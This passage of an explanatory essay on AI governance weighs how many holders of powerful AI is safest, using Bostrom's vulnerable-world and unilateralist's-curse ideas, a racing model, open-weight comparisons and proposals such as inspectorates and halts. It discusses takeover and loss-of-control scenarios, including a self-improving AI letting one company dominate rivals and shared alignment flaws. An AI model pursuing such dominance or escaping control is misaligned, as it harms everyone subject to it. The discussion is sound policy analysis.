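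|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 19% | 13% | 35% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2% | 41% | 2% | 53% |

Ten holders do best in the basic model, but all these numbers are invented, and changing them can change the best number of holders. If each holder's risk of causing a catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 1%, the combined risk is about 11% with 10 holders and 7% with 50, so 50 holders are safer than 10. If each holder's risk is 5%, one holder is safer than 10. The model also counts tyranny and mass death as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than tyranny would prefer fewer holders than the table suggests.

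Holders might be able to defend one another. Suppose each of the other holders has an independent 10% chance of stopping an attack. With 50 holders, an attacker's chance of getting past the other 49 is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.6%. The combined risk then falls from 41% to 2%, and having many holders is clearly safest. But this is true only if the defence is fairly good. If each of the others has only a 1% chance of stopping an attack, the combined risk is still 28% with 50 holders, compared with 18% with 10.

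The holders might also share an alignment flaw, perhaps because they all train their systems the same way. If the original 1% risk comes entirely from one shared flaw, it stays at 1% however many holders there are, because their systems fail together or not at all. Adding holders would then reduce tyranny without making a catastrophe more likely. But the chance of a shared flaw could be much higher than 1%. The last column of the table adds a 20% chance of a flaw that ruins everyone, on top of the other risks. Changing the number of holders can't remove this risk, and the flaw could also disable the defenders. With strong mutual defence and 50 holders, the added 20% would raise the combined risk from 2% to 22%.

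### The case against wide access

Publishing a model's weights could create thousands or millions of holders, so even a tiny risk from each would matter. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them would cause one is 63%.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks that humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, not careful policy, and that we can't put a ball back once we've drawn it.

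His main example is a world of "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could instead make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, secrecy would eventually fail because other physicists would discover the method. Governments could ban glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. A few people would use the bombs for extortion, for revenge or out of curiosity, destroying many cities.

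The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

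Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. Nobody has shown that an AI model would be a black ball. Someone who learned from an AI how to make a pathogen would still have to make it, and Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, rather than letting people buy machines to make it themselves. Such controls would reduce the danger from AI without restricting who can use it.

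A more general defence against black balls would be far more intrusive. Bostrom thinks it would need worldwide real-time surveillance, which would also be very useful to a tyrant. People who fear terrorists with AI more than governments with AI may accept that risk, but they can't use the hypothesis to judge how large it is.

Wide access can be dangerous even if every holder means well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, because one overly optimistic member is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), a reply to the published version of the paper, begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimated the item’s value.

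Suppose five companies have similar models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do harm worth 1. Each company estimates the effect with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. A company will then wrongly conclude that publishing does good about 16% of the time. If each company can decide alone, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1-0.84^5 \approx 0.58$$

With ten companies, the chance would be 82%. If the five companies instead agreed to follow a majority vote, it would be only about 3%. This assumes that their errors are independent, but companies that all profit from publishing might well make the same mistake.

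Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that people in this situation should give more weight to what the others think. One reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that the three concede that history doesn't clearly support such a rule. People who defied a consensus have often turned out to be right. Officers who refuse to take part in a coup and employees who expose wrongdoing also act on their own judgement, so a society that discouraged all unilateral action would lose one of its main protections against tyranny. The argument for conformity is strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

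Scott Alexander applied a similar worry to AI in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The post responds to an interview that Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave when they announced OpenAI in 2015. Asked whether publishing their work would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that many AIs would probably restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong thing to worry about, because anyone who could control the first superintelligence would already have solved the hardest problem.

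He proposed a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it's safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win a fair race because he can skip the tests. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers will join him and give him a lead. But open publication lets the most careless person decide how fast everyone moves, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's discoveries and switch on a superintelligence while Dr. Good is still testing.

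Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and were easy to control. Many people would then have similar systems, and sharing them would keep any one person from becoming too powerful. He thought openness would be disastrous if AI improved suddenly and were hard to control. So far, several companies have stayed within a few months of each other, as Alexander would expect if progress were gradual, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that control is difficult.

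His argument is weaker where he dismisses the danger of concentrated power. He expected the US government to break up or regulate a company that became too powerful, but this is no protection if the head of the government is trying to seize power.

### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled this kind of race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team $i$ has a capability $c_i$, set by chance, and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c_i-s_i$ wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

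A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ measures the enmity between the teams. If $e=0$, a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and if $e=1$, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s_1$, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below $s_1-\Delta$. Winning this way is worth about $s_1-\Delta$ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s_1$. It will therefore overtake if

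$$s_1-\Delta > (1-e)s_1$$

or, after rearranging, if $s_1 > \Delta/e$. The leader can keep its lead only by choosing a safety level no higher than $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity ($e=1$), the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If $e$ falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40%. If $e$ is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

More teams can make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the top team's average lead over the second is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of teams. The average chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 91% with ten.

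Armstrong and his colleagues also found, surprisingly, that information increases the danger. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster with these settings is 50% instead of 67%. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to, because it might already be ahead.

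The model assumes that one winner takes everything, precautions always slow a team down, and nobody can enforce an agreement. It also leaves out tyranny. In the model, a single team has no reason to hurry and can take every precaution, so a monopoly looks perfectly safe. A real monopolist could still be wrong about whether its AI was aligned, or could use an aligned one to rule everyone else.

But fear of tyranny does affect the race through $e$. A team that expects a rival to dominate the world will hate losing and take more risks to win. If everyone knew that no winner could abuse its position, $e$ would be lower and the teams could be more careful. So limits on the winner's power could also make a technical catastrophe less likely.

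### The case for wide access

Musk and Altman argued in 2015 that most people are good and can restrain the few who aren't, as long as those few don't have a vastly superior AI. The case for many holders also rests on competition and local knowledge. If one developer's AI hides something, a rival's AI may find it. A government with several suppliers can replace one that makes threats. Hospitals, banks and software companies can use good AI to protect themselves without permission from a central authority that may not know what they need.

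Altman still worries about the political effects of restricting access. In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, Wheatley (2026) reports that he thinks fear of losing control of AI could concentrate power, because frightened people may decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". The surveillance Bostrom describes is such a trade. Altman's company benefits when governments restrict AI less, but the concern doesn't depend on his motives.

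Mutual defence works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. To help defenders, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack others. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools for judging whether online claims are true. Buterin wants defences that don't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous, because that authority might be dangerous too.

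In the model of 1, 10 and 50 holders, defensive acceleration would raise each holder's chance of stopping an attack, and this can make wide access much safer. The main difficulty is timing. People can copy a model's weights within hours, but fitting air filters in the world's schools and offices would take years. Suppose attackers get a dangerous capability $L$ months after defenders do, and defenders need $D$ months to use it to protect everyone. Defence then arrives in time only if

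$$D < L$$

Publishing the most advanced models immediately makes $L$ close to zero. Supporters of defensive acceleration therefore have a reason to delay publication in fields where protection takes a long time, such as biology. In software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, a short delay might be enough.

A moral argument also favors many holders. If only a handful of people decide the long-term future, they may all overlook something important. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use great power exceptionally well. A random group of 25 people has a 0.25% chance of including such a person, while a random group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. One such person could do a lot of good if the others didn't care about the same resources or were willing to trade. Powerholders with different values can also challenge each other, whereas a dictator may hear only from people and AI systems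 that agree with him.

But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. If one person in a million does, a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of a million has a 63% chance. The people who seize power are also unlikely to be a random sample, since 25 officials from one government, or 25 engineers from one company, probably have more similar values than 25 strangers.

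These two effects can be separated, because including more people's values doesn't require giving each person a separate superintelligence. Millions of voters can influence a shared project without any one of them gaining the power to use it to release a pathogen. Moral diversity is therefore a better argument for broad political control than for publishing model weights.

### How close are open models to closed ones?

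Open weights distribute more power when the published models are better. Test scores suggest that Wheatley exaggerates in writing that Chinese companies, nearly all of which publish their weights, have matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a 58 in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new open model, compared with 44 for Kimi K3, another Chinese one.

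That is a gap of about 12 points, but it depends a lot on the date. In early September the best closed models scored 53, only about 7 points above Xiaomi's figure, and a single release later that month added the other 5. Index points also don't measure how many months behind the open models are, or whether those models could help someone build a weapon. Companies may have better unreleased models, in which case the public scores understate the gap.

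If open models are far behind the best closed ones, they are less dangerous in the hands of terrorists, but they also do less to protect people from a company or government that has the best closed model. If they are close behind, keeping the best models closed only briefly delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, and anyone relying on restricted access needs to prepare for that spread.

In 2015 Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Wheatley notes that OpenAI now keeps its most powerful models closed, though it released two open-weight models in 2025. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and Wheatley notes that it declined to endorse such models in July 2026.

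### An inspectorate, a joint laboratory or common rules

In October 2026, Altman described three ways the race to superintelligence could end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which broke the story, reports only that he told employees about them, though some later accounts, including one from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, called this a memo. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) says he did so at an internal meeting in the week of 13 October.

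One possibility was an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks how countries use nuclear material. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor how much computing power everyone was using. Altman called another possibility the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The leading companies would merge into or work under a single organisation similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. This organisation would supply models to participating countries.

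In the last scenario, one company's AI would learn to improve itself and make the company so rich that it could cut off its rivals' GPUs (the chips that train AI), or "melt everyone else's GPUs". The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes Altman as saying "Obviously I think that one's terrible" and reports that he favoured the inspectorate.

Altman called the last outcome the "Eliezer plan", which is misleading. According to Antena 3, Yudkowsky gave burning all GPUs as an example of something a responsible group might need to be able to do to stop more dangerous developers. He and MIRI now want governments to stop the race by treaty, not a company to win it.

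Inc. Russia adds that Altman complained about how few workable proposals there were for limiting the speed of development. He also said OpenAI couldn't let itself fall behind. Its leaders planned to choose a position within a year, and the company would keep competing while they considered how to end the race.

The inspectorate and the joint laboratory would limit different risks. A third option, keeping several developers but making them follow common rules, is closest to what companies are now trying.

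| Arrangement | Effect on loss of control | Effect on tyranny | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Inspectors can find unsafe projects before release | Several holders remain | States can hide projects or expel inspectors |
| Joint laboratory | Members have no reason to race each other | Members can block each other | One flaw, or one seizure of power, affects everything |
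| Several developers under common rules | Shared limits give cautious companies more time | Rivals can resist each other | Companies may write weak rules or break them |

The IAEA's history gives mixed evidence on whether an AI inspectorate would work. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while the agency was inspecting its declared sites, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone itself. Large AI data centres are easy to detect because they use so much electricity, but a thief can copy a finished model far more easily than steal a stock of uranium.

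CERN is a weaker precedent for a joint AI laboratory than it looks. Its members have shared their discoveries since 1954 partly because a particle accelerator can't be used to conquer another country. A joint AI laboratory would remove the race between its members and, judging by the racing model, that could help a great deal. But it would also put the best researchers and most of the chips in one place, so a group that seized it would have no strong rival. Members could reduce this risk by requiring several governments to approve any important use and by keeping a separate team of auditors with its own AI.

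OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started working on common rules. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Infobae calls the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and says it is modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Infobae also describes it as a smaller version of the "Demis plan", but a standards body would leave the companies separate and competing, so it is better classed as common rules.

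The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch the group by early 2027 without government oversight. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest labs from smaller competitors. They have commercial reasons to object, but they may also be right. Strict rules can make AI safer and still reduce the number of holders, because small companies may not be able to afford the required tests.

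On 30 November OpenAI proposed more specific rules in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants to keep competition, partly because competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

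OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and it has already published its own scores. Inspectors would need a common measure to enforce a shared limit. But in the racing model, a company that sees a rival close behind may cut its precautions, so there is reason to be careful about publishing scores before anyone can enforce the limit.

Governments have also tried to set common rules. The "Paris call for AI safety and security", which six countries and ten AI companies had backed by November, commits the companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, and that nobody knows how the signatories will enforce it. Reuters' *US administration officials met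 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but the companies still choose their own auditors.

Countries without leading AI companies could put some additional pressure on those companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their markets only if they accept tests and audits. This would spread authority over AI without creating more superintelligences. It would work best on companies that need foreign customers, and much less well on a military project or a company whose AI had made it rich enough to do without them.

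### Would enforcing a halt concentrate power?

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports. MIRI wants a halt, which would be much stricter. Either policy would let some officials decide who may use large numbers of chips, and a government could abuse this power to weaken foreign competitors or punish a company that had criticised it.

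That power would still be much smaller than the power of a superintelligence. IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant, but they don't own any bombs. Similarly, officials who could close a data centre wouldn't gain an AI that could run an army or replace the civil service. The danger would be greater if the enforcers exempted themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five countries as nuclear-armed states, while the other members agreed not to build bombs. An AI treaty that let a few governments continue secret research "for defence" could leave them with a monopoly on superintelligence and a legal right to attack anyone who tried to catch up.

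A halt might also require more surveillance as time passed. Suppose research cuts the computing power needed to build a particular system by two-thirds every year. After five years, developers would need only $1/243$ as much. A training run that once took 16 chips two years would take the same chips three days, or a single chip about seven weeks. Inspectors would have to watch individual chips instead of only large data centres, which is much closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes. MIRI would try to prevent this by restricting the research, but officials would then be deciding what scientists may study and publish.

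In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests a way to slow AI without letting the enforcers shut down rivals and spare allies. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same approval would work for every chip, so the bodies could stop all of them or none. A pause would also interrupt useful work, and a state that made its own chips could leave out the mechanism.

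The number of people a halt depends on also matters. If inspectors from rival countries must agree before anyone can close or reopen a data centre, a single leader will find it hard to exploit the system, though needing their agreement also makes a halt slower to enforce and easier to block. As long as people do the inspecting and enforcing, some of them can refuse an order to abuse the system. That protection would disappear if the enforcers handed the job to an AI that obeyed one government.
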